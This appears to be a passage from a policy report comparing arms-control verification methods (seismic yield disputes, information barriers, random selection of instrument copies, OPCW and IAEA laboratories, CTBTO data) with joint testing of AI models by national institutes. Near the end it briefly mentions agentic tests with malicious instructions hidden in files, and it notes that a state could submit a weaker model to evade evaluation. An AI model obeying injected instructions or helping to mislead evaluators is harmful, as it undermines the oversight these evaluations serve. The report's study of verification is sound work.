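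Reagan held that arms control had no value unless both sides complied fully, and that large cuts in nuclear weapons would require effective verification. He could point to a large Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk that broke a different treaty. Even Hafemeister, a critic of the testing charge, calls the radar a clear violation. The State Department maintained that distant seismic methods did not measure yields accurately enough. In his statement on the day of the Nevada test (Reagan Library, 1988), Reagan called CORRTEX "the most accurate technique available" and hoped the experiment would persuade the Soviet Union to accept its routine use.

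The 1974 arrangements would have let each country report the yields of its own calibration explosions, with no independent check. A state that wanted to test above the limit could have understated those yields to make its later tests look smaller. On-site measurement solved this problem, which the Office of Technology Assessment acknowledged had led many experts to doubt the value of such data.

The evidence for van der Vink and Paine's account of the bias is much stronger than the evidence for their account of the motive. Several kinds of data support a larger correction, but the claim about motive rests largely on the former official's article, anonymous White House officials and the pattern of American decisions. Their article is also not entirely independent of the congressional study, which van der Vink directed. The two explanations can both be true, because an uncalibrated method left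 room for several readings of the same data, and officials who distrusted the Soviet Union or disliked a test ban could choose the reading that suited them.

The joint experiment also benefited from the improvement in relations after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, without which American scientists would probably not have been working at Semipalatinsk. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the chance to talk with American physicists had mattered more than the measuring procedures. Nobody can tell how much the data contributed to the settlement, as opposed to the politics.

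The case therefore supports only a limited lesson for AI treaties. Because their separate instruments had no common calibration, the two governments argued for more than a decade, and measuring the same explosions together gave both data to test their methods. The case does not show that a single shared instrument would have worked better, since CORRTEX also depended on assumptions about the rock. States could copy the experiment by running all their harnesses on the same AI model, but this would show only how far the harnesses disagreed. A country that explodes a bomb can measure the yield independently to within about 10 percent, while a new AI model has no such reference score.

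## Inspection equipment that both sides had to accept

In the test-ban dispute, each government could measure distant explosions with instruments the other had never approved. That is impossible inside another country's weapons plant, because both sides must check an instrument before the host will admit it and the inspectors will trust its readings. Equipment that satisfied both sides is the closest precedent for a jointly certified tool.

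Inspection equipment is hard to agree on because the raw readings from a warhead can reveal how it is built. Engineers therefore enclose the detector in an *information barrier*, a combination of hardware, software and procedures that releases only answers the two sides have agreed on. A green light, for example, might mean that a container holds more than 2 kilograms of plutonium. This protects the host but gives the monitoring party little more than a light as evidence. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues (2010) warn in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool* that even several such lights may inspire less confidence than ordinary readings.

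### Who builds the instrument

A 2012 paper by MacArthur and colleagues on host certification and authentication describes three ways to develop an instrument. In the first, the inspectors design, build and test it, and the host then examines it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, works this way in most of its inspections. The inspectors know their own machine, but the host has to let a foreign device near its secrets and may want a long time to study it. *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, by Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, reports one estimate of up to 18 months.

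In the second, the host builds the instrument and the inspectors get a chance, often a very limited one, to examine it. The United States built such a system and showed it to a Russian delegation. According to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration*, the visitors chose a sample for the Americans to measure again. They could approach the equipment only after the Americans had shut it down. Visitors in that position can see that a machine produced consistent results that day, but they can't rule out a hidden function.

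The third way is joint development, in which the two sides design the instrument together, cooperate as far as possible on building and testing it, and each keep an identical "gold copy". This makes it harder for either side to hide a component, but it takes a lot of time and cooperation, and experts who have worked on one design together may overlook the same mistake. It also does not settle who handles the machine last. On a slide about this problem, MacArthur and colleagues described each side's attitude to the other as "we don't want you to build it".

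Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, assumes that the host will supply even jointly designed equipment, because it has to meet the safety and security rules of the host's facility. Brotz, in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, counts equipment as host-provided if the host was the last to have sole control of it, whoever made it, so a commercial product can also count as host-provided. Benz and Tolk (2018), in *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment*, propose dividing the instrument into modules and letting each side supply the ones that matter most to it, with some way for the other side to trust them.

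### Choosing a copy at random

MacArthur and colleagues propose a procedure that starts with a joint design and several copies of the finished instrument. The host examines all the copies and certifies that they will protect its secrets. The monitoring party then picks one copy at random for the inspection and another to take home. The two sides store any others under joint seal as spares.

The copy that the monitoring party takes home never measures a warhead, so it contains no secrets. The party's engineers can take it apart completely to look for any difference from the agreed design. Meanwhile, the two sides test the chosen copy together in the host's building and then use it.

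Suppose that there are four copies and that the engineers always recognise a doctored one. If the host has doctored two, the chance that the monitoring party picks a doctored copy for the inspection is 2/4. Two of the three remaining copies are honest, so the chance that it then takes an honest one home is 2/3. The cheating succeeds with probability 2/4 × 2/3, or one in three. In general, if the host doctors *d* of *n* copies, the probability is

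(*d*/*n*) × (*n* − *d*)/(*n* − 1).

| Copies doctored, out of four | Doctored copy used, none examined | Doctored copy examined | No doctored copy used or examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Two | 33% | 50% | 17% |
| Three | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| Four | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The host has at most a one in three chance of cheating successfully, and at those odds it has an even chance of getting caught. If it doctored two of four fresh copies before each of five inspections, it would have only a 3 percent chance of never being caught.

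Making more copies helps only a little. With ten copies and one examined, a host that tampers with five still succeeds 28 percent of the time. Examining more of them helps much more. If the engineers take home five of the ten to examine, the host's best chance falls to 10 percent. But every extra copy costs money, and someone has to guard it.

All these figures depend on a perfect examination. If the engineers recognise a doctored copy only half the time, a host that doctors all four will succeed half the time.

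The copies also have to stay identical after the random selection, which is hard to ensure when one of them is a large machine deep inside the host's territory. The 2010 paper therefore concludes that random selection changes the problem of authentication without solving it. The monitoring party gains time and privacy for its examination, but it must still be sure that nobody has altered either copy since the selection. MacArthur and colleagues suggest building instruments from small modules, such as a neutron detector made of six separate slabs. Monitors could then take home one slab instead of a whole detector, though very small parts would be easier to lose track of.

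The joint test before the inspection could miss a doctored machine. Ideally, the monitoring party would test the machine with a sample whose identity the host didn't know. But a realistic sample contains kilograms of plutonium, and the host controls the building, so the host would almost certainly know which sample was inside. A doctored machine could then give correct results during the test. An electronic pulse generator could imitate different samples, but it wouldn't test the detectors.

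### Mistakes that every copy shares

Random selection does not reveal a mistake in the agreed design. If both sides have overlooked a way to imitate plutonium, all four copies will share that weakness, and the engineers who take one apart will find that it matches the design exactly.

For software, checking copies is the easier part. Brotz explains that inspectors can compare a program with a trusted copy bit by bit, or compare *hashes*, short fingerprints calculated from a file. Any change to the file will almost certainly change its hash. The parties can check every copy instead of drawing lots, but they still have to trust the computer, because a doctored one could report the expected hash while running something else.

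An exact comparison shows only that a program is the one the parties approved. To find out whether it deserved approval, the parties need what Brotz calls a *functional comparison*. Inspectors compare the source code with the written requirements, and then the compiled program with the source code. At each step they check that the program does everything the parties agreed on and nothing more. Brotz expects such comparisons to leave some doubt, and many of the tools for them don't yet exist. He suggests testing the tools by having one organisation deliberately alter designs and another try to find the alterations.

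The requirements have no earlier document to be checked against, so no comparison would reveal a mistake in them. Because an AI test harness is mostly software, design errors like this are a bigger worry than tampered copies.

### Machines that never entered service

Governments have tried several versions of joint acceptance, with very different results.

| Equipment | Who supplied it | Who could examine it | Used in real inspections? |
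|---|---|---|---|
| Neutron detectors under the INF and START treaties | The inspecting country | The host, before use | Yes |
| AVNG plutonium-measuring system | Russia, with American funding | Both sides took part in the design, but American observers followed the demonstration from another room | No |
| UK–Norway information barrier | Both countries | Both countries | No, only in research and exercises |
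| Open Skies aircraft and sensors | Usually the observing country | All treaty members | Yes |

The United States, Russia and the IAEA started the Trilateral Initiative in 1996 so that the agency could monitor nuclear material the two countries no longer needed for weapons, including plutonium that still had a secret shape or composition. The experts found that every measuring method could reveal secrets if inspectors saw the raw data, so they settled on three yes-or-no questions: whether plutonium was present, whether its mix of isotopes was typical of weapons, and whether its mass exceeded an agreed minimum.

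They also considered how inspectors could trust the equipment. According to Cliff and colleagues, they thought the most workable plan was for the states to make several copies and for the IAEA to take one away to examine and seal the others. The Los Alamos physicists later described a similar procedure.

The two governments ended the project in 2002, after nearly 200 meetings. Its working group reported "no technical problem" that would prevent the IAEA from doing the job. Yet Cliff and colleagues and *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) both list equipment authentication among the questions still open when the project ended. Both judgements may be fair, since a machine can measure plutonium correctly before anyone has worked out how to convince the inspectors that it does.

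The initiative probably ended for reasons other than distrust of the equipment. The United States wanted to submit whole plutonium cores from its warheads, while Russia wanted to melt its cores into two-kilogram balls first. New governments in both countries also had other priorities.

One machine remained after the project ended: the AVNG (Attribute Verification with Neutrons and Gamma Rays), which measured plutonium in sealed containers. Smith and Macarthur (2019) record in *AVNG* that all three parties took part in the initial design and the United States paid for the system. VNIIEF, a Russian nuclear research institute in Sarov, built it.

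*AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke et al., 2010) describes how the institute showed the system to American and Russian observers over three days in June 2009. The machine was in a secure area, while the Americans sat in a conference room elsewhere, followed the work by telephone and watched each morning's video in the afternoon. To check that the video was current, they asked the operators to wave at the camera at particular moments. They also handed over unpredictable objects each day, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for them in the recording. At one point they chose which plutonium sample the operators would measure next.

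The machine had an open mode, which displayed detailed readings for unclassified samples, and a secure mode, which showed only the lights. Grooves in a container signaled to the machine that its contents were unclassified. On the last day, the operators measured one sample in the open mode, filled in the groove in its container and measured it again as though it were secret. They also opened a door during a secure measurement and cut the power during another test, and the machine shut down as designed. It gave the right pattern of lights for every sample, including one that gave off neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium.

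The waving and the baggage tags were good evidence that the video was genuine, but they could not show that the machine had no hidden function. The demonstration also seems not to have included the hardest case, a sample with exactly 2 kilograms of plutonium and an isotope ratio of 0.10, which put it on both thresholds. The institute had prepared this sample, but it isn't among the measurements that Kondratov and colleagues describe. Luke says that joint measurements on known plutonium samples were the first step towards authenticating the system, and concedes they were not an ideal solution.

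Luke still concludes that adversaries can design such a system together, though it takes a great deal of work. The experts met twice a year in the early stages and held monthly conference calls, but he thinks they should have communicated more. The project took much too long, partly because of budgets, policy decisions and staff turnover. Its task was unusually narrow, because the two sides had already agreed on the three questions and on the need for an information barrier.

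He also noticed that the Russian information barrier resembled earlier American ones. He attributes the resemblance mainly to the similar secrets both countries had to protect, and less to their cooperation. In the programming experiments, features of the task likewise led separate teams to the same mistakes.

Britain and Norway worked together from 2007 to 2015 on how to verify the dismantling of warheads. Cliff and colleagues call it the first such collaboration between a country with nuclear weapons and one without. The two countries developed an information barrier and practised an inspection with their roles reversed, in which Norway played the nuclear power and British officials played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. A radioactive cobalt source replaced the plutonium so that Norway could take part fully without learning any weapon secrets. Because the two governments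 were friendly and had no real violation to hide, the exercise could test procedures much better than resistance to cheating.

Mayhew and colleagues write that, as of April 2026, no treaty had used any of the systems developed to confirm a warhead's identity without revealing secrets.

### Detectors that inspectors did use

Inspectors have used simpler instruments for decades. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It banned the Soviet SS-20, which had three warheads, but allowed the larger SS-25, which had one. American negotiators worried that the SS-25's sealed launch canister could conceal an SS-20, and the Soviet Union agreed to let inspectors measure the neutrons coming out of the canisters. *Radiation detection in treaty verification* notes that this was the treaty's only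 verification provision that dealt with the nuclear parts of the weapons.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes how this worked. In the summer of 1989, an American team measured both kinds of missile at two Soviet bases, and its Soviet escorts confirmed the readings. These became the benchmark for later inspections. A missile passed if its reading was within 50 percent of the benchmark. Otherwise, the Soviet side had to open the canister. Inspectors could also pick one canister at random and have it opened regardless of its reading, which gave them a check that didn't depend on the detector.

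The *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions* let the host refuse any equipment with capabilities unrelated to the inspection. The inspectors' team leader could explain what the item was for. If the escorts still objected, the item stayed behind and both team leaders sent their written views to their governments, leaving diplomats to resolve the disagreement.

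The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) had much more detailed rules, set out in the US Department of State's *Annex 15 Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment*. Before first using its detectors, the inspecting country had to give the host one of each item, except the radioactive source used to check the detectors. The host could examine or buy these items and had 30 days to decide whether to permit that model of equipment.

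The inspecting country then brought complete sets to the host's territory. The host had five days to examine them and could partly dismantle them while the owners watched, as long as it did no damage. The sets were then stored in tamper-proof containers in a secure room, with up to three sets at each point of entry. Each arriving inspection team checked the containers, chose a set and tested it with a radioactive source of known strength. The detector's sensitivity had to be within 15 percent of the laboratory value marked on it.

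At the site, the host's escorts took the measurements and the inspectors watched. One use was to confirm that a cruise missile was not nuclear. The escorts first took two background readings well away from the missile and averaged them. If the average was *B* counts, the missile passed as long as its own average reading at each of up to four points was no higher than

*B* + 4√*B*,

rounded up to a whole number. With a background of 100 counts, for example, the limit was 140.

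The formula makes false alarms very rare. Radiation counts vary by chance, with a variance about equal to their average, so the mean of two readings has a variance of *B*/2. The difference between two such means has a variance of *B* and a standard deviation of √*B*. The margin is therefore four standard deviations, which chance alone would exceed about once in 30,000 comparisons. However, a margin this wide could let a weak source go unnoticed, and it grows with the background. The rules therefore required the escorts to find another place for the background readings if the average was above 450 counts, where the margin would be 85. Inspectors could also have a radioactive source placed inside an empty container to check that its walls weren't blocking radiation.

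In 2018 American inspectors used a new radiation detector in Russia for the first time under New START, the successor to START. *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* (2018) explains that the detector, developed at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, also served to confirm that objects were non-nuclear. New START has since expired, and no treaty has replaced it.

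These detectors show that rival states can accept an instrument for real inspections, but they are weaker evidence that states would accept a single shared tool. The START rules refer to separate American and Russian sets of equipment, each with its own counting time. The two countries shared a procedure, and each had the right to examine the other's instruments. The detectors' task was also easier than the AVNG's. They only counted neutrons, and the host was willing to let inspectors see the counts, so neither side had to trust an information barrier.

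### Open Skies and the power to refuse

Under the Open Skies Treaty, which came into force in 2002, members used separate tools that needed joint approval. They could fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to photograph military sites. A country normally brought its own aircraft and cameras, but the country being observed could insist on providing the aircraft.

Experts from all the member states could take part in certifying each type of aircraft and its sensors. The treaty limited how much detail the pictures could show, and for ordinary cameras the limit was about 30 centimetres. During certification, the aircraft photographed targets of known size, and the experts worked out how low it could fly without breaking the limit. The observed country could inspect the aircraft again before a mission, and its officials flew on board. The members did not share aircraft, but any of them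 could obtain copies of the pictures.

In September 2018, experts from more than 20 countries examined a new Russian aircraft, the Tu-214ON, which carried digital cameras. The United States refused to sign the certification, then reversed its decision within days. Russian officials complained that the American delegation had given no technical reason for refusing. Some American officials had long worried that digital cameras would help Russia gather intelligence, a concern that a test of picture detail could not settle.

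A right to refuse faulty tools therefore also lets a party delay sound ones. In this case the refusal did little damage because it affected one new aircraft, and Russia still had older ones that the members had certified. If every party to a treaty depended on the same tool, a refusal to approve an update could leave all of them with an outdated tool or with none.

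## Shared samples and data analysed by several countries

If countries can each examine the same material with their own instruments, they don't have to agree on a single one. To monitor chemical weapons, civilian nuclear material and nuclear tests, international organisations collect samples or recordings, and laboratories or government centres in several countries analyse them separately.

### Chemical weapons laboratories

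The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) relies on designated laboratories, which are national laboratories that have qualified to analyse its samples. OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* lists their uses, which include inspections of chemical plants and investigations of alleged attacks. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, at least two of them must analyse any sample that inspectors send off-site. The convention has no voting rule for settling disagreements between laboratories. The OPCW's staff compile the results and include them in the inspection report.

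According to *Sample Proficiency Test exercise*, a document from Lawrence Livermore, a designated laboratory receives the real sample, a control sample and a blank in three containers, and does not know which is which. If the laboratory finds nerve agent in the blank, it has probably contaminated its own equipment. The OPCW can put a known chemical in the control sample to check whether the laboratory finds it.

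A control sample led to a public dispute in 2018, after someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Britain identified the poison as a Novichok nerve agent and asked the OPCW to check. An OPCW team collected its own samples, and the designated laboratories confirmed the British identification. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, then said that a Swiss laboratory had also found BZ, a different chemical weapon. The OPCW replied that its own staff had put an ingredient of BZ in the control sample to test the laboratories. Only people who trusted the OPCW's record of what was in each container could accept this explanation. The laboratories also agreed only on what the poison was, not on who had made and used it.

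### Passing the entry test

According to OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026), a laboratory must be accredited by a recognised body and have taken part in at least three of the last five *proficiency tests*, in which laboratories analyse samples whose contents the organisers know. Its three latest ratings must be three A's, or two A's and a B. It normally has to take a test every year to stay on the list. In March 2026 the list had 29 laboratories in 24 countries, but four were suspended and could not receive real samples.

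A South Korean laboratory prepared the samples for the test that ended that month, and a Spanish one helped evaluate the results. OPCW (2026) reports that 12 of the 25 regular participants earned an A by identifying all seven chemicals with enough evidence. Eight missed one chemical and got a B, three got a C, and two identified fewer than half and got a D. A Hungarian laboratory reported all seven chemicals but got a D because its data were not sufficient for any of them. Laboratories that made errors must explain the cause and the remedy in writing before they can enter another test.

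Nine of the 25 laboratories failed on the same chemical, N-(2-hydroxyethyl)thiomorpholine, and no more than four failed on any other. Eckhardt and Lee predicted this pattern for programs written by separate teams, which tend to fail together on difficult inputs. If the OPCW had picked two of the 25 laboratories at random, the chance that both failed on this chemical would have been 12 percent. The average failure rate across all seven chemicals was 16 percent, and two laboratories failing independently at that rate would both fail only 2.6 percent of the time.

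But the OPCW would not have sent a real sample to any of those nine. Seven were not on the list of designated laboratories, and the other two, in India and Romania, had recent ratings too low to qualify. Eleven regular participants were designated and had good enough records, and all eleven identified all seven chemicals. They included laboratories in China, Russia, Iran and the United States. An entry test can therefore remove many coincident failures by keeping out weaker laboratories, though seven is a small sample of the chemicals inspectors might find.

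The tests are also easier than real cases in two ways. When the Livermore document was written, participants received sets of two containers and knew which was the blank. They also knew they were being tested, so a laboratory could assign its best chemists and take more care than usual.

### Nuclear dust without a country's name

The IAEA, the agency that checks civilian nuclear material, avoids part of this problem. Its inspectors wipe surfaces in nuclear facilities with cotton cloths ten centimetres square to collect dust. Wagman explains in *Detecting Nuclear Material Smaller Than a Pin* that they first swipe their own clothes so that analysts can account for particles the inspectors brought with them. They work in pairs, and only one inspector touches the dirty cloths.

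When the swipes arrive, the IAEA's laboratory relabels them and screens them for radioactivity. Analysts then assign each sample to at least two laboratories. In 2021 the agency collected more than 470 swipe samples, and 16 outside laboratories analysed about 80 percent of them. These laboratories do not learn which country or site a swipe came from. The agency also mixes in quality control samples that they can't distinguish from the rest, to check their routine work.

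Anonymous samples make it harder for a laboratory to favour its own government or accuse a rival. This matters more because the IAEA's network covers relatively few countries. An older IAEA fact sheet lists 18 outside laboratories in nine countries, while the OPCW's designated laboratories are in 24. An AI model would be harder to anonymise than a cotton cloth, because its style or its answers about itself could reveal who made it.

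Laboratories can analyse the same dust correctly and still report different results. In *bulk analysis*, chemists dissolve the whole swipe and measure the average composition of the uranium on it. In *particle analysis*, they examine particles one at a time. Suppose a swipe carries 999 particles of natural uranium, which is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, and one particle of the same size that is 90 percent uranium-235. Bulk analysis would give an average of about 0.8 percent, close to the natural level, while particle analysis could find the one particle that is nearly weapons-grade.

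Averaging the two laboratories' results would hide the most important finding. In the process Wagman describes, the laboratories enter their results in a secure database, and the agency's own analysts evaluate them alongside everything else they know about the country. If one laboratory had also failed on its quality control samples, the analysts would have a reason to doubt its results. But the evaluation depends on their judgement, and outsiders can rarely check it because the results are confidential.

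### What it means for two laboratories to agree

The OPCW's tests mostly ask which chemicals are present, so OPCW's *Criteria for Acceptable Performance of Laboratories in Proficiency Testing* rejects the direct use of scoring rules designed for quantities. When two laboratories do measure the same quantity, they can compare their results with the statistic

En = (x₁ − x₂) / √(U₁² + U₂²).

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two results, and U₁ and U₂ are their *expanded uncertainties*. An expanded uncertainty is the margin on either side of a result that should contain the true value about 95 percent of the time, usually two standard deviations. The results agree if En is between −1 and 1. Even when both laboratories are sound and their margins are correct, En will fall outside that range in about 5 percent of comparisons.

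Suppose that one laboratory finds 4.50 percent uranium-235 in a sample, with a margin of 0.10, and another finds 4.30 percent, with a margin of 0.12. Then

En = 0.20 / √(0.10² + 0.12²) = 0.20 / 0.156 = 1.28,

and the results disagree. If the second laboratory had claimed a margin of 0.20, En would have been 0.89 and the same two results would have agreed. A laboratory can therefore pass by being vague. Umweltbundesamt (2026), Austria's environment agency, uses En alongside a *z-score*, which divides a laboratory's error by a spread that the organisers set, so a wide margin does not help.

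En can't reveal an error that both laboratories share. Let *t* be the true value, *b* a bias common to both, and e₁ and e₂ their individual errors. Then

x₁ − x₂ = (*t* + *b* + e₁) − (*t* + *b* + e₂) = e₁ − e₂.

A bias shared by both laboratories cancels when their results are compared, however large it is. Suppose a country declares its uranium to be 4.85 percent uranium-235 when the truth is 5.20 percent. Both laboratories calibrated their instruments with the same faulty reference material, so their readings are 0.35 percentage points too low. They report 4.81 and 4.89 percent, with margins of 0.10 and 0.12 as before. En is −0.51, so the laboratories agree and appear to confirm a false declaration. The American seismic formula could likewise have led several analysts to the same inflated Soviet yields.

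A proficiency test can expose the bias because the organisers know the right answer. If they send both laboratories a sample certified at 5.20 percent, with a margin of 0.03, and use the certified value as x₂, En is −3.7 for one laboratory and −2.5 for the other, so both fail. They would both pass, however, if the organisers had certified the sample with the same faulty reference material.

A shared reference also makes the ordinary comparison too lenient. Suppose uncertainty about the reference material contributes 0.08 to each laboratory's margin. This uncertainty affects both results equally, so it can't explain a difference between them. Without it, the margins shrink to √(0.10² − 0.08²) = 0.06 and √(0.12² − 0.08²) = 0.089. A gap of 0.15 between the results then gives an En of 1.39, which shows that the laboratories disagree, whereas the full margins give 0.96 and make them appear to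 agree.

### One set of recordings for every government

Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, governments share recordings instead of physical samples. The treaty organisation (CTBTO) has 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337. They monitor for explosions underground, in the oceans and in the air, and sample the air for radioactive material. The facilities send their data to the International Data Centre in Vienna, which gives every member government access to the raw data and to the Centre's standard lists of events. Many countries analyse the data again at their own national data centres. Governments make the final judgement under the treaty on whether an event was a nuclear explosion.

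Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, describes how the Vienna centre makes its event lists. Software looks for moments when the ground's recent motion is much stronger than its average over a longer period. It then works out which signals from different stations could have come from one source. Analysts correct the resulting list and publish the Reviewed Event Bulletin. About 60 percent of the bulletin's events come from the automatic list, and analysts find the rest in other ways, including by searching the recordings again.

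In February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Brumfiel (2026), in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, reports the evidence presented by Christopher Yeaw, a State Department official. A station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 450 miles away, at China's Lop Nur test site. Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. China denied the charge.

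On 6 February, before Yeaw gave these details, CTBTO (2026) said its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear explosion at that time. On 17 February, CTBTO (2026) added that the network had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart. Their estimated locations are about 60 kilometres apart, but estimates from such weak signals may be poor. The organisation could not determine the cause of the events with confidence. Its network can reliably identify nuclear explosions only if they are equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far smaller. The two statements are compatible, but someone who read only the first might have thought the network had recorded nothing.

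Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that monitors nuclear tests, took a position between the American and Chinese ones. He agreed that the ratios of different seismic waves fitted an explosion. But the signal was weak and came from a single station, so he could neither confirm nor rule out a test. An explosion of that magnitude would normally have a yield of perhaps tens of tons. If China had set it off inside a large cavity to muffle it, the yield could have been hundreds of tons or even a kiloton.

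The standard bulletin could easily have missed a small event there. Kitov estimates that its coverage of the region is complete only down to about magnitude 4. He reprocessed three days of the network's data by comparing it with the signals of 76 known events. The bulletin listed one event for that area and period, while his method found 30, including 12 on 22 June. Most occurred during the day, which suggests mining and other industrial work. Kitov didn't identify any of them as the alleged test, and no analyst had reviewed them.

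His method makes different mistakes from the standard one. It can detect much weaker signals, but only from sources near an event the network has already recorded. An explosion at a new location might not resemble any of the 76 known signals. In earlier studies, analysts who reviewed lists made by this method added 50 to 70 percent more events than the bulletin contained. All the added events met the data centre's own criteria. Two analyses of the same recordings can therefore differ greatly when one uses more sensitive software.

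Analysis centres can disagree about strong events too. The one event in the bulletin had a magnitude of 3.87 and a depth of zero. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, cites an American geological agency's record of what was apparently the same event. That record gives the same minute, but a magnitude of 4.1 and a depth of ten kilometres. Depth matters because nuclear devices are not tested that deep. Here the location settled the question, since the event was about 200 kilometres from the test site. CSIS also studied satellite images of Lop Nur and found nothing that supported or disproved the American claim.

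The dispute remains unresolved. If the treaty were in force, a government could ask China for an explanation and request an on-site inspection, which at least 30 of the 51 members of the executive council would have to approve. But nine countries that must ratify the treaty before it takes effect, including China and the United States, have not done so. Outside experts could only publish competing assessments. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* notes that some of them pointed out that the CIA had initially mistaken an earthquake for a Russian test in 1997.

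The United States has since tried to improve its own analysis by setting off conventional explosives in a tunnel, an experiment meant to make muffled explosions easier to recognise (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*). The joint experiment of 1988 gave both governments a measured explosion at the disputed Soviet site, but a tunnel in another country can't calibrate signals from Lop Nur in the same way.

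### What is common and what is separate

| | Chemical weapons | Nuclear safeguards | Nuclear test ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common material | Samples, controls and blanks | Anonymous swipes and hidden quality control samples | Recordings from one network |
| Common rules | Accreditation, entry tests and standards of evidence | IAEA certification and instructions for each analysis | Standard processing and event lists |
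| Separate work | Analysis in national laboratories | Analysis in national laboratories and the IAEA's own | Analysis in national data centres |
| Who interprets the results | The OPCW reports them, and governments decide what to do | The IAEA | Each government |

When laboratories analyse the same material, they cannot disagree because they examined different things. But their analysis cannot correct an error or deception that occurred before the material reached them. If inspectors wipe the wrong surface, every laboratory may correctly report that the cloth is clean. In an AI test, the host party could hand over a weaker model than the one it uses, and every country's test software would correctly give it a low score.

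Laboratories can also share analysis software. Flinck, Kalliovirta and Vanninen (2023) created a control sample for chemical forensics, which uses traces in a chemical to investigate its origin. Eleven laboratories analysed the sample, and their results did not differ significantly when they used the same data-processing software. This shows that different laboratories' instruments can produce comparable data, but the laboratories' agreement could not have revealed an error in the software they shared.

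AI developers can copy a model exactly, which is easier than dividing a chemical sample evenly. It is harder to make a model whose correct test result is known in advance, because no one can add a measured amount of hacking ability to a model as a chemist adds a substance to a container. To check the scoring step alone, organisers could prepare recordings of attempts, establish the correct scores by hand, and mix these recordings with real ones. National teams that scored them wrongly would fail even if they all made the same mistake. This would not test the agent software or the model-serving software, because teams would not need to run either to score a recording.

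## What happened when several institutes tested the same AI model

Government institutes have begun to test AI models together, much as laboratories that check for chemical weapons analyse the same samples. They mostly do this through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose members are nine countries and the European Union. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. China is not a member, so these exercises show how well friendly governments can compare results, but not how well rivals can.

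### Three institutes and two platforms

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes this first direct trial. The teams used two testing platforms, Inspect from the British institute and Moonshot from Singapore. Their experts met every week.

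On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. Yet the model scored 96.4 percent in the American test, 94.8 percent in the British one and 89.9 percent in the Singaporean one.

Chance can't explain Singapore's result. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, and the error margins the American and British teams reported are consistent with using all of them. If Singapore also used the full set, its score had a standard error of √(0.899 × 0.101 / 1,319), or 0.83 points, while the American score's was 0.51 points. The standard error of the difference was therefore √(0.83² + 0.51²), or about 0.97 points. The actual difference was 6.5 points, more than six times as large. The true standard error of the difference was probably smaller than 0.97 points,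 because both teams asked the same questions.

The teams shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to the rule for extracting the final answer from the model's text and the limit on how many tokens the model could use to reason. Once these settings matched, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 percent, a gain of about 83 correct answers.

This is good evidence that a second tool can expose an honest mistake. Singapore's first figure was plausible, and a team working alone might have published it. But the teams had to share their code and full logs to find the cause. They also had no reason to want a low score, whereas a state under a treaty limit might have been content with 89.9 percent.

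The British score stayed 1.6 points below the American one, a gap of about two standard errors. The gap could be due to chance or to a remaining difference in method, such as the choice of worked examples.

In their second comparison, the teams deliberately wrote different prompts for SQuAD2.0. This test measures reading comprehension and includes questions that the text doesn't answer, to see whether the model makes up an answer.

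| Institute | Worked examples | Instructions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | None | Basic, no step-by-step reasoning | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four | Basic, no step-by-step reasoning | 77.5 |
| US | None | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |

If a treaty had set a limit of 80, the model would have been illegal in one country and legal in two, although nobody had made an error. A majority vote would have declared it legal. That is probably the wrong answer for a limit on dangerous abilities, because the American result shows that the model can score higher with more careful instructions.

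The highest score isn't always the fairest, though. If a team keeps adjusting its prompt on the questions it uses for its reported results, the prompt will end up suiting those questions and not much else. The network's later guidance from NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in such work. It recommends adjusting prompts on one set of questions and reporting results on another that the testers have not looked at.

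### A bigger exercise with less variety

A second exercise followed in February 2025. The third tested models working as agents and was published on 17 July 2025, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give the full report in *International Joint Testing Exercise*. The nine participants used shared software in each half of the exercise, so it shows less than the pilot about how separate tools compare and more about the errors a shared tool can contain.

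The first half of the testing covered fraud and leaks of private information. Singapore ran every test on Moonshot, and the other institutes translated the tasks and checked the results. There were 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some were requests to do something harmful, and others included a malicious instruction hidden in a file that the agent had to read. An attempt passed if the agent behaved safely.

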